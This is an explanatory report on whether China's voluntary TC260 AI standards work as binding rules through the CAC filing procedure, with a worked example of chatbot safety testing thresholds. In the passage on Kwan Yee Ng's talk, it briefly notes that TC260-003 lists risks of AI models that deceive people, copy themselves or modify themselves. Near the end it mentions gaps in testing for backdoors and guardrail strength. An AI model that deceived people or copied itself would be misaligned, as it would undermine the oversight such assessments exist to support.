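# Are China's voluntary TC260 AI standards mandatory in practice?

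## What TC260 publishes and what the law requires

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, writes most of China's standards on AI safety and security. (Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so English titles of the same document often differ.) Nearly all of its AI texts are legally voluntary. But many companies that want to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must first submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. Some TC260 texts are used in that procedure, so a company may not be able to ignore a text just because it is legally voluntary.

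### The committee and its regulator

TC260 is a committee of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards body, which also represents the country in international organisations such as ISO. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, reports that China's cabinet, the State Council, created SAC in 2001 and that the State Administration for Market Regulation administers it. TC260 is therefore formally under the market regulator.

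TC260's AI work follows the CAC's lead more closely than the chart suggests. The CAC began as an office for controlling online content and became the country's leading AI regulator. It proposed the national standard on labelling AI-generated content, and TC260 was responsible for producing it. The CAC's deputy director, Wang Jingtao, addressed TC260's plenary in Zhuhai on 31 March 2026, according to the agenda from SESEC (2026), the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, a project that follows Chinese standards for Europe. The connection goes back to at least August 2016, when the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that shares its staff with the CAC, issued a policy on strengthening cybersecurity standards. China Justice Observer's *Several Opinions on Strengthening National Network Security Standardization* (2016) lists the policy as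 still valid. The agency that receives companies' filings therefore also helps shape the documents those companies test themselves against.

In 2024, a TC260 working group on emerging technologies still handled AI, along with quantum computing, blockchain and cloud computing. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) shows that AI had its own group, WG9 on AI security, by the Zhuhai meeting.

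Companies, universities and state institutes draft the standards. Article 16 of the Standardization Law requires the members of a technical committee to represent the interested parties and come from a wide range of fields. One of the state institutes is the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists speakers from the institute, Huawei and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory at the Zhuhai meeting, though a speaker is not necessarily a drafter.

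TC260 must openly invite organisations to help draft a national standard, but it need not do so for a technical document, which it issues in its own name. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* describes the drafting of TC260-003, the 2024 technical document on generative AI services. No European company was among the principal drafters. Foreign and domestic firms could ask the drafters questions at closed-door briefings, but had to send any comments by email. TC260 chose a technical document because it was quicker to issue and companies urgently needed to know how to comply with the new rules on generative AI.

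### Five kinds of document

The table runs from the strongest legal force to the weakest.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Status in law | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | SAC, with State Council approval or authorisation | Companies must follow it | GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content, in force 1 September 2025 |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAC | The state encourages companies to follow it | GB/T 45654-2025 on the security of generative AI services, 2025 |
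| Technical document | TC260 | No rank as a national standard | TC260-003 on the security of generative AI services, 29 February 2024 |
| Practice guide | TC260 | No rank as a national standard; short guidance on one task | Drafts on AI browsers and on the interaction of AI agents, 29 July 2026 |
| Governance Framework | TC260 | None; a catalogue of risks and countermeasures | Version 1.0, 9 September 2024 |

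The order of the last three rows is conventional. Article 2 of the Standardization Law recognises national, industry, local, social organisation and enterprise standards, and a text that TC260 issues by itself falls outside these categories. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes technical documents as preparatory material for a national standard, or as interim "quasi-standards" where no national standard exists yet. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) was an interim document of this kind until the recommended standard in the second row was issued.

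TC260 can also develop practice guides quickly. It allowed two weeks for public comment on the two drafts in the table, according to USITO (2026), a body that tracks Chinese technology policy for American companies. The distinction between these guides and technical documents is not always clear, even to specialists. On 19 May 2026, TC260 released ethics guidelines for AI applications under the number TC260-005, which puts them in the same series as TC260-003. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) introduces them as a practice guideline, while *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) quotes their official description as a "principle-based and reference technical document". The difference does not matter to a company, since neither form is binding by itself.

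Of TC260's AI documents, the *AI Safety Governance Framework* is the least like a set of binding rules. The introduction to Version 1.0 (2024) states that its purpose is to promote consensus and coordinated effort among governments, companies, researchers and others. New versions followed in 2025 and 2026.

### How a standard acquires legal force

The current Standardization Law dates from November 2017 and took effect on 1 January 2018, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 2 distinguishes mandatory standards from recommended ones. SESEC's translation, *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), reads: "Mandatory standards must be implemented. The State encourages the adoption of recommended standards."

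Article 10 reserves mandatory national standards for health, the safety of life and property, national security, environmental security, and the basic needs of economic and social management. Under Article 11, recommended standards meet common needs, supplement the mandatory standards, and guide industries. Their requirements may not be lower than those of the mandatory standards (Article 21).

Article 25 bans making, selling, importing or supplying a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. A company that breaks this rule faces civil liability under Article 36. Under Article 37, it also faces administrative penalties, a mark on its credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. The law contains no penalty for a company that chooses not to adopt a recommended standard.

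In *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard*, the Chinese legal scholars Chen and Liu (2024) argue that even a mandatory standard is not law. They say it contains technical requirements rather than rights and duties, and that companies must follow it only because a statute orders them to. If they are right, any force a TC260 standard has comes from a separate legal rule, and such a rule can give force to a recommended standard as well as a mandatory one. This can happen to a recommended standard in three ways.

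One way a standard becomes binding is by citation in a law or a ministry's rule. Xi and Liu (2026) explain in *The Reference to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws* that everyone who must obey the law must then also obey the standard. They also show that the highest-level laws seldom cite standards. The Cybersecurity Law refers to standards in three articles (11, 24 and 25), and each time only to the "mandatory requirements" of national standards. Xi and Liu searched the national database by keyword and found 1,488 cybersecurity standards of all kinds, of which five were mandatory national standards. The law's references therefore cover about 0.3 percent of the total.

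Ministries go further and can make a voluntary standard mandatory by citing it in their rules. The 2007 measures on the graded protection of information systems, which the Ministry of Public Security issued with three other bodies, refer to standards 20 times, 16 of them by title. Article 10 requires operators to set the protection level of their systems according to a named grading guide, which is the recommended standard GB/T 22240. The guide was first published in 2008, so for a year operators were required to follow a guide that did not yet exist. The wording of a citation also matters. Under Article 12, operators must build their security facilities "in accordance with" a mandatory standard but only "with reference to" several recommended ones, which is a looser instruction.

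A company can also bind itself to a recommended standard by declaring that it follows one. Article 27 of the Standardization Law requires enterprises to disclose the number and name of the standards they follow, including recommended ones, and their products and services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards. If a provider announces that its chatbot conforms to a GB/T standard but the chatbot does not, Article 36 makes the provider liable in civil law. The administrative penalties in Article 37 do not apply, because they cover only mandatory standards. In AI, such declarations probably matter most for companies that advertise conformity to win customers.

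The last way a recommended standard can become binding is through a contract. In *违反强制性标准的合同效力认定*, a study of contracts that breach mandatory standards, Zhou (2023) explains that standards enter a contract through the parties' agreement or a provision of law. A bank buying a language model could cite a recommended standard by number in the purchase agreement, and the seller would then be in breach if the model didn't meet it. For exports, Article 26 leaves the technical requirements entirely to the contract. Contractual obligations bind only the parties who signed, and no regulator is involved.

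### The labelling standard

GB 45438-2025 is an example of a standard with full legal force. TC260 opened the draft for comment on 14 September 2024 and closed the consultation on 13 November. The standard was adopted on 14 March 2025 and took effect on 1 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Consultation on Mandatory National Standard Labeling method*. Companies therefore had five and a half months to prepare.

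The CAC's own labelling rules took effect on the same day. They require providers to label AI-generated content, and the standard specifies how, with visible or audible marks that users will notice and hidden marks in the file's metadata. Because the standard is mandatory, Article 25 of the Standardization Law forbids a provider to supply the service if it labels its images in some other way.

Few TC260 texts are mandatory. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists another recent mandatory standard, GB 46864-2025, but it covers wiping data from electronic products, not AI.

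### Article 17 of the Interim Measures

Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services gives TC260's voluntary AI texts most of their practical importance. The CAC and six other bodies issued these binding rules in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public (Article 2). A company that provides its model to others through a programming interface counts as a provider (Article 22), so the rules apply to it even if another company runs the chat interface.

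Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* applies only to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (English copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, 2023). Providers of these services must carry out a safety assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms under the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the April 2023 draft was broader and would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for an assessment before offering a service to the public. In the final text, the provider carries out the assessment.

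The filing duty uses an online registry that the 2021 recommendation rules set up. Developers use it to submit information on how they train and deploy an algorithm, along with a security self-assessment. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes the registry as a reusable tool that regulators carried over from one regulation to the next. They also carried over the test of public opinion and social mobilisation.

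The Interim Measures never define that phrase. The nearest thing to an official definition is in rules that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in November 2018 on assessing internet services of this kind. Those rules list forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming and similar services, then add any other service that gives the public a channel to express opinions or can move people to take part in particular activities. The drafters had social media in mind. A chatbot that talks with one user at a time is not obviously a channel for public opinion, but millions of people may get its answers on political events. The last category is broad enough to include it, and the regulator decides whether it does.

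Providers that break the Measures face penalties under existing statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those statutes don't cover the violation, the authorities can warn or publicly criticise the provider, or order it to correct the fault. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service (Article 21).

No article of the Measures, including Article 17, cites a standard, which would be the most direct legal route to making one mandatory. SESEC describes the Measures as requiring an assessment under TC260-003, but the instruction to use that document appears in TC260-003 itself, as the text in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* shows.

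### Three senses of "mandatory"

People who disagree about whether TC260's standards are mandatory often mean different things by "mandatory". In the strict sense, an action is mandatory if a law or binding rule requires a company to take it and attaches consequences to failure. Labelling content as GB 45438-2025 prescribes is mandatory in this sense, and so is the safety assessment under Article 17, whatever method the provider uses for it.

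A requirement can also be a condition of filing, meaning that no law imposes it directly but the CAC and its provincial offices accept only filings that meet it. This may have the same effect as a legal duty for a company that must file, because the company cannot lawfully launch without the filing. The requirement does not affect a company that uses a model only among its own staff. Conditions of filing are harder to observe from outside than legal duties, because the evidence is in how officials handle applications, not in a published rule.

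In the weakest sense, a standard is a yardstick, a non-binding text that regulators or courts use to judge whether a company met a binding duty. The Interim Measures contain many duties that could be judged this way. Article 4 requires "effective measures" against discrimination and Article 7 requires them to improve the quality of training data, but neither explains what counts as effective. Tang and Wu (2026), in *Feasible Connection between National Standards and Novel Laws*, argue that the definitions and methods in a national standard can fill such gaps, using a recommended standard on data classification as their example. Chen (2022), in *作为规范的技术标准及其与法律的关系*, a study of technical standards and the law, holds that officials and judges should defer to standards in most cases, because working out the technical facts afresh would take too many resources, but should set a standard aside where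 a better tool exists for the case at hand. On that view, a company may depart from a standard if it can show that its own method is effective.

Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) reports that TC260's draft of the 2026 ethics guidelines was meant for developers, providers and users, and might "also serve as a reference for competent authorities".

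## The case that filing turns the standard into a requirement

The Interim Measures do not explain what a safety assessment should contain, but TC260's texts do. Many people who advise companies on filing conclude that a provider has little choice but to follow those texts, whatever their legal rank.

In the month the Measures took effect, Xie and Zhao (2023), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, called filing and assessment the core regulatory requirements for generative AI, but they could explain them only from the existing rules and what they described as limited practical experience. TC260-003 came out six months later. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a commentary published the same day, describes the document as legally unenforceable but also as the only fairly detailed standard for the assessment. It distinguishes texts in which industry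 promotes good practice from texts that regulators want and companies widely follow, and it places TC260-003 closer to the second group.

SESEC similarly wrote that the document set a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* even called the 2023 draft a national standard, which it was not. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), writing for the law firm Fangda Partners in *China Trends and Developments*, told businesses operating in China that 2026 marks a shift toward "enforceable technical standards" and that they should look for compliance gaps immediately.

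### A filing, step by step

The CAC runs an online registry for algorithm filing and a separate procedure for generative AI services. Yin and colleagues call the combination "dual filing". The second procedure starts at the provincial office and is done largely on paper, and it is the one where TC260's texts matter.

The *Compliance Filing Guide for Generative AI Services* (2026), an unofficial handbook supported by a Beijing law society, gives the most detailed description of the filing process. A company in Beijing first telephones the municipal CAC, which emails it an information sheet. The company returns the sheet with a description of its model, waits its turn and takes the model to the office for a test. It receives the filing form only if the model passes. Guangdong also tests models first, and expects two or three people from the company's product, compliance and algorithm teams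 to attend. In Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu, a company can get the form by contacting the office. On 30 April 2024, Shanghai's CAC announced its own arrangements for accepting filings (Mok, 2024, *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*).

The form covers the model's functions and intended users, any filed model underneath it, the sources and size of its training data, the safeguards around it and the results of the safety assessment. Five annexes go with it:

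1. the safety assessment report
2. the service agreement with users
3. the rules that staff follow when they label training data
4. the list of blocked keywords
5. the set of test questions

The company submits all this with working test accounts. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model itself. If it finds problems, the company revises and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office sends the file to the central CAC, which brings in experts, consults the industry and public security ministries, and tests the model again. A company that fails at this stage must start the filing over. If it passes, it receives a filing number, which it must display in its product, and the CAC adds the service to a public list.

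According to the handbook, a company should allow about five months for preparing data, training and tuning before submitting anything. Some local governments pay companies that complete a filing. Jiaxing, a city in Zhejiang, gives them 1 million yuan.

### What the provincial offices ask for

TC260-003 has a chapter on keyword lists and banks of test questions, which the Interim Measures do not mention. Guangzhou's official filing guide, which describes the same route from provincial office to central CAC, requires both items but does not name any TC260 text.

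The same guide has a less obvious parallel with TC260's texts in its requirement for two kinds of test account, one with the provider's additional content review switched on and one without it. The pass rate in TC260's texts applies to a model's original answers, before any further processing, so reviewers could not measure it using only the public product with its filters running. They would need unfiltered access to check that figure, though they may also want it for other reasons.

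The handbook says explicitly that the assessment should follow the *Basic Requirements*, the title that TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 share. It reports that Guangdong requires at least 10,000 blocked keywords covering 17 types of risk, and test questions covering 31 types, the same numbers that TC260 uses. Guangdong is stricter in one respect, since it asks for 200 keywords for each of the 17 types, while TC260 suggests 200 for eight of them and 100 for the other nine. This raises the combined minimum across the individual types from 2,500 keywords to 3,400. The handbook also warns that some provinces expect more than 10,000 keywords in total.

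This evidence is limited because the handbook is a practitioners' account of what officials want, and the official Guangzhou guide shows only that the required materials are of the same kind. The filing duty is also older than TC260-003, so the committee may have written down some things that reviewers were already requesting. Either way, an applicant has to produce the keyword list.

### From TC260-003 to GB/T 45654-2025

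In the general provisions of TC260-003, TC260 wrote that the document contains requirements "that providers must follow". In the next sentence, it tells providers who are filing to assess themselves under Chapter 9 and submit the report. Under that chapter, the provider records a separate result, with evidence, for every provision in the four preceding chapters. If it assesses itself, at least three responsible people sign the report, including the company's legal representative.

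The chapter also allows a provider to use a different measure if it explains the measure in detail and proves that it is equally effective. If a service does not meet some provisions, the overall conclusion is that it meets the requirements "partially", and the document does not require the CAC to refuse the filing in that case.

GB/T 45654-2025 ranks higher than TC260-003 but has milder wording. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the word "supports" in the new introduction to describe the standard's role in work such as filing and registration management, testing and evaluation. The new standard omits the sentence about what providers must follow and the instruction to submit a report. The assessment methods are now in Appendix B, which the Chinese original labels *ziliaoxing*, or informative.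 Appendix A, the list of risks, was normative in TC260-003 and is now informative too.

The table shows where the main thresholds ended up. In these documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Threshold | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 types of risk | Normative appendix | Appendix A, for reference |
| No data source with over 5% illegal or unhealthy content | "Shall" | "Shall", in the body |
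| At least 90% of outputs acceptable | "Shall" | "Shall", in the body |
| Training data at least 96% acceptable in a manual check and 98% in a technical check | "Shall" | Appendix B, for reference |
| At least 10,000 keywords | "Should" | Appendix B, for reference |
| At least 2,000 test questions on generated content | "Should" | Appendix B, for reference |

The 5 percent limit and the training-data pass rates apply at different stages. A provider checks each source before and after collecting from it, and drops the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. It then filters the data it has kept. The 96 percent pass rate applies to a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the filtered data. The provider also checks at least a tenth of all the data with keywords and classification models, and the 98 percent rate applies to that check.

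The change of wording therefore most affects the training-data rates, which went from requirements to reference methods. The keyword and question totals were already recommendations, and under TC260-003 a provider could miss a recommendation without affecting its overall result. The 5 and 90 percent rules are still requirements of the standard, and the 90 percent rule still depends on the 31 risks, because an acceptable output contains none of them. A few rules became looser. For example, under TC260-003, providers had to act against a user, such as by suspending service, after three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row or five in a day, but the new standard lets the provider choose the number.

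On paper, a provider can now conform to the standard while using its own test methods, but its position in the filing process has changed much less. Article 17 still requires an assessment, the provincial office still expects a report, and there is still no other official method. The handbook, published after the new standard took effect, still instructs companies to base their assessment on the standard. GB/T 45654-2025 also omits the old provision on equally effective measures, so a company that departs from Appendix B has no written procedure for justifying its choice.

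One deleted rule shows how far filing practice can differ from the standard's text. TC260-003 required a provider that builds on another company's foundation model to use one that is on file with the regulator. Geopolitechs warned that enforcing this rule would hurt the Chinese start-ups then using Llama 2, an American open-weight model. GB/T 45654-2025 omits the rule, but the handbook still lists building on an unfiled foreign open-source model as a common filing mistake and advises companies to prefer a filed one. If reviewers still apply the rule, applicants have to meet expectations that the current standard does not fully record.

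The filing argument is also weaker for TC260's other standards. The introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 says only that providers "may" use it together with GB/T 45674 on data annotation and GB/T 45652 on training data.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to launch Xiaotang, a hypothetical chatbot that answers only in Chinese text. The company follows Appendix B and starts with the test questions.

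The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. Each of these 17 needs at least 50 questions. The other 14 need at least 20 each: five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful answer in sensitive services such as medical information. The minimum for individual risks is therefore

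17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 850 + 280 = 1,130 questions.

The bank needs 2,000 questions in total, so the company must write 870 more, on any of the risks. It should also update the bank at least once a month.

Section B.2.2.2 then requires two checks. The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge Xiaotang's unfiltered answers. It again draws at least 1,000 and judges the answers by technical means, such as keywords and classification models. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable in each check. If 912 answers are acceptable in the manual check and 900 in the technical one, Xiaotang passes. If the results are 950 and 899, it fails, because the higher manual result cannot make up for the 89.9 percent in the technical check.

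A careful company will aim for more than 90 percent, because a model whose answers are acceptable exactly 90 percent of the time would reach 900 out of 1,000 in only about half of checks, and it has to do so twice. At a true rate of 92 percent, it would pass a single check about 99 times in 100.

To pass, Xiaotang must answer some delicate questions and refuse others. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tests at least 300 from each set. If it tests 300 from each, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 from the first set and no more than 15 from the second. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot that refuses every question about Chinese history would probably fail.

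If Xiaotang falls short, Appendix B classes the result for model output as non-compliant. The CAC then decides what happens to the filing. The company's own figures are not conclusive, because the provincial and central offices each run their own tests.

### Services that do not have to file

This pressure does not apply to those who do not have to file, including the researchers and internal users whom Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), also of Han Kun, noted that the drafters added this exclusion after public comments, and that it reassured companies that wanted to use the technology internally to work more efficiently.

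The exclusion is narrower than some companies assume. The handbook warns that a public beta test counts as a public service if anyone can join. It also says that any service offering the public information or interaction may meet the test of public opinion and social mobilisation. Advisers have reason to be cautious, but a company that wrongly assumes it is excluded will have launched without the required filing.

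A larger group of services only has to register. This lighter procedure is still available for products that directly call a model already on file, usually through an API. In *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, updated in August, Sabio (2026) tells foreign companies that an app or connected device built this way will probably need only registration. According to both the Guangzhou guide and the handbook, registration does not require a safety assessment report.

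The claim that filing makes the standard compulsory is therefore too strong for these services, although TC260's methods still play a part. According to the handbook, a company that registers still submits blocked keywords, test questions and a test account, and the provincial office still tests the product. The model it calls has also been through a full filing, which included its own assessment report. The exemption ends when the company changes that model, so if it fine-tunes the model on its own data and offers the result to the public, it needs a full filing.

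## The case that most TC260 documents remain guidance

Filing gives practical force mainly to one TC260 text, the *Basic Requirements*. Most of the committee's other AI texts have no similar procedure. Companies do not report whether they followed the Governance Framework, and the Standardization Law has no penalty for ignoring a practice guide. On this view, TC260 publishes such texts so that officials, companies and researchers can agree on the risks and try out responses before anyone writes a rule.

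Much of TC260's work is still at an early stage. Its AI group, WG9, met in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

The government can issue rules when it wants to forbid something, which is more direct than publishing a TC260 document. Its rules on AI companions, for example, ban providers from offering minors a virtual partner or family member (Article 14). TC260's 90-page report on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, is research, so it contains no rules for a company to break. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, described both in its newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

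### Guidance inside the filing

In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI arranges the country's AI policy in layers, with binding regulations as the harder measures and voluntary standards as the softer ones. TC260's work belongs to the soft layer. Ng also says that companies' safety assessments "largely follow" TC260-003, the technical document of February 2024. The two statements are compatible because the layers rank measures by legal force, not by how closely companies follow them.

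Ng notes that in TC260-003, TC260 also advised providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. TC260 set no concrete tests for these risks, and the first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, did not specify them. So even the document that applicants followed most closely had some passages that gave a reviewer little to check.

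This could change without a new standard. Ng notes that regulators worried about biological weapons could ask developers to cover them in their assessments. The filing procedure would then create the obligation, and TC260 might write the test afterwards.

### The Governance Framework from 1.0 to 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* has never been part of the filing. DataGuidance's *Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* describes the 2024 version as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard.

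Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares Version 1.0 to a declaration and Version 2.0 to an instruction manual. TC260 replaced general advice with more than 30 measures for stages from research to everyday use. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies that deploy models should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities. The added detail makes the Framework easier to apply but does not require anyone to apply it.

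In the official announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC called Framework 2.0 a TC260 technical document. TC260-003 has the same label, yet companies preparing a filing can hardly ignore it. The label is therefore a poor guide to how binding a document is in practice. That depends on whether officials ask for what the document sets out when they decide on an application.

Some of the Framework's measures would also be hard to enforce as written. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis, gives an example from Version 2.0, the risk that a flaw in an open-source model can spread into every product built on it. TC260's countermeasure is that assessment of the problem "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. An inspector could not tell from that sentence whether a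 company had done enough. The *Basic Requirements*, in contrast, give figures, such as the 90 percent pass rate for a model's answers.

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), on the state news agency Xinhua's website, TC260 prepared the text under the CAC's guidance with companies, research institutes and the CAC's data and technology centre. The new version has separate guidelines for developing, deploying, operating and using AI, and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. But its stated purpose has hardly changed since 2024. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee says it hopes to build further "practical consensus" on preventing and managing AI risks.

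Two experts from state bodies involved in the drafting gave a more mixed picture that week in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described an evaluation system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. The prospect of a spot check gives companies a good reason to read the Framework. However, Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said that compliance testing still had gaps and that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Until those tests exist, regulators can't consistently hold companies to the Framework in these areas. Regulators would also need a legal basis for any penalty, which the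 Framework does not provide.

### Carnegie's reading: guidance that may soon become rules

Sheehan and Singer write that Framework 2.0 is "not a binding regulatory document". They compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), since both offer guidance that could inform later standards or regulation. But they think China is likely to turn its guidance into binding technical standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States.

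Sheehan and Singer, writing in October 2025, cite what happened after Version 1.0 of the Framework as evidence. In January 2025, four months after its release, TC260 published a draft *AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)*, which mapped the current and future standards needed to put the Framework into effect. Standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the time they wrote.

The labelling example is weaker evidence than it first appears. TC260 opened the draft of GB 45438-2025 for comment five days after it released Framework 1.0. The drafters must have started work before the Framework came out, so the two texts may reflect the same priorities. The Framework could have helped companies anticipate the duty to label, but that duty came from the standard and the CAC's rules.

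Sheehan and Singer also consider whether TC260 wrote the Framework mainly for foreign or Chinese readers. If the main audience is foreign, the Framework is largely diplomacy and is weak evidence of future obligations in China. This reading has some support, since TC260 published official English translations of both versions and linked the first to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal.

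They conclude that the Framework's audience is mostly domestic: standards bodies, ministries and AI developers. TC260 released Version 2.0 during Cybersecurity Week, a Chinese event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different AI initiative. They also think the Framework has already led to domestic standards. The signs are similarly mixed for Version 3.0, which has a bilingual text but was also launched at Cybersecurity Week.

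If Sheehan and Singer are right about the audience, future rules are more likely to resemble the Framework. That still does not make the Framework binding now. Its domestic readers include the officials who would write those rules, but advising them on what to regulate does not oblige companies to follow that advice. Sheehan and Singer also suggest that some of the guidance might never become regulation, because officials hope that standards and model evaluations, which they can update often and develop with leading technologists, will make burdensome new regulations unnecessary.

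### Risk grading, from idea to draft standard

TC260 has already built on one of the Framework's ideas, risk grading. In Framework 2.0, it proposed grading AI risks by how intelligent the system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. It called on sector regulators to adapt the grading to their own fields. Ten days later, according to Sheehan and Singer, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for risk grading.

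TC260 published its draft AI security classification and grading standard on 15 July 2026. China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes a two-step method. A developer or operator first classifies an application by its setting (such as healthcare or finance), task (such as generating content or controlling a machine) and capabilities, then grades it by the likelihood and severity of harm. The five levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, human cognition and ethics.

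The overall grade is the strictest applicable level. Suppose a hospital uses AI to control a robot that delivers medicine. If the risk to information is "general" but the risk of physical injury is "major", the whole application is "major".

The draft describes how developers and operators can carry out grading, but it does not establish who has to. TC260 has not fully settled the criteria either. Scale of use is one of the three grading factors in Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0, but it is not one of the draft's three bases for classification. It may still count toward the severity of harm, since a fault in a widely used application affects more people. A company that built its internal procedures around Framework 2.0 might have to redo part of them when the standard is final.

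China Briefing gives 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments on the draft grading standard and suggests that TC260 allowed 14 months because it expected substantial industry input. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* gives the same date. The year is probably an error for 2026. The draft came out exactly 60 days before 13 September 2026, and TC260 also allowed exactly 60 days for comments on the labelling standard. If the deadline was 2026, the drafters are now dealing with the comments. The labelling standard took four months from the end of consultation to adoption, and at that pace the grading standard would be adopted in mid-January 2027.

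It is still a draft and binds nobody. If adopted as a recommended standard, it would remain voluntary unless a sector regulator required companies to use it to grade their applications. TC260 has started on the sector-specific work. In July 2026 it sought participants to draft AI security documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting, according to China Briefing.

### A practice guide on emergencies

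When companies want help with a single task, TC260's practice guides are the texts they are most likely to consult. In the foreword to its January 2026 draft guide on AI application security, TC260 says the guides publicise cybersecurity standards and knowledge and offer guidance on applying the standards. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and two of China's largest state-owned banks helped draft that guide, as did the CAC's data and technology centre, so the regulator's staff know what is in it.

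Issue 23 of *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, summarises a guide on emergency response for generative AI services that TC260 released on 22 September 2025. The guide covers three kinds of incident: harmful or illegal content, data breaches or tampering, and cyberattacks. Companies assign each incident to one of four levels based on the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the second-highest level, and large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security belongs to the highest. The guide also covers response teams, drills, monitoring, suspending a service, retraining a model and reviewing what went wrong.

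No regulator appears to require companies to adopt this guide. Concordia AI cites no rule that makes it compulsory, and an emergency plan is not among the five annexes to a generative AI filing. Concordia AI writes that the guide requires companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, but a practice guide cannot create a legal duty to report. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to prepare emergency plans and report incidents. A company breaks no law by sorting incidents into three levels instead of four, but it may break the Cybersecurity Law by hiding a serious data breach, whether or not it has adopted the guide.

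Lawmakers had an opportunity to give TC260's AI texts more force when they revised the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, five weeks after the guide came out. Under the new Article 20, which covers AI, the state will improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. According to Concordia AI, the article creates no new binding obligations for AI developers.

### Wen Yuheng's middle position

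Two days after the release of Framework 3.0, the state broadcaster CCTV published an interview with Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law who works on AI law. The interviewer on *News 1+1* asked how guidance that is not compulsory law could lead companies to act. Wen agreed that the Framework is not compulsory but called it a *biaochi*, or measuring stick, according to *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), which the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 reproduced from CCTV. Wen said regulators can measure companies against the Framework when supervising them, so companies should make sure they meet it first. Wen added that companies that follow it voluntarily will earn more trust from consumers and users.

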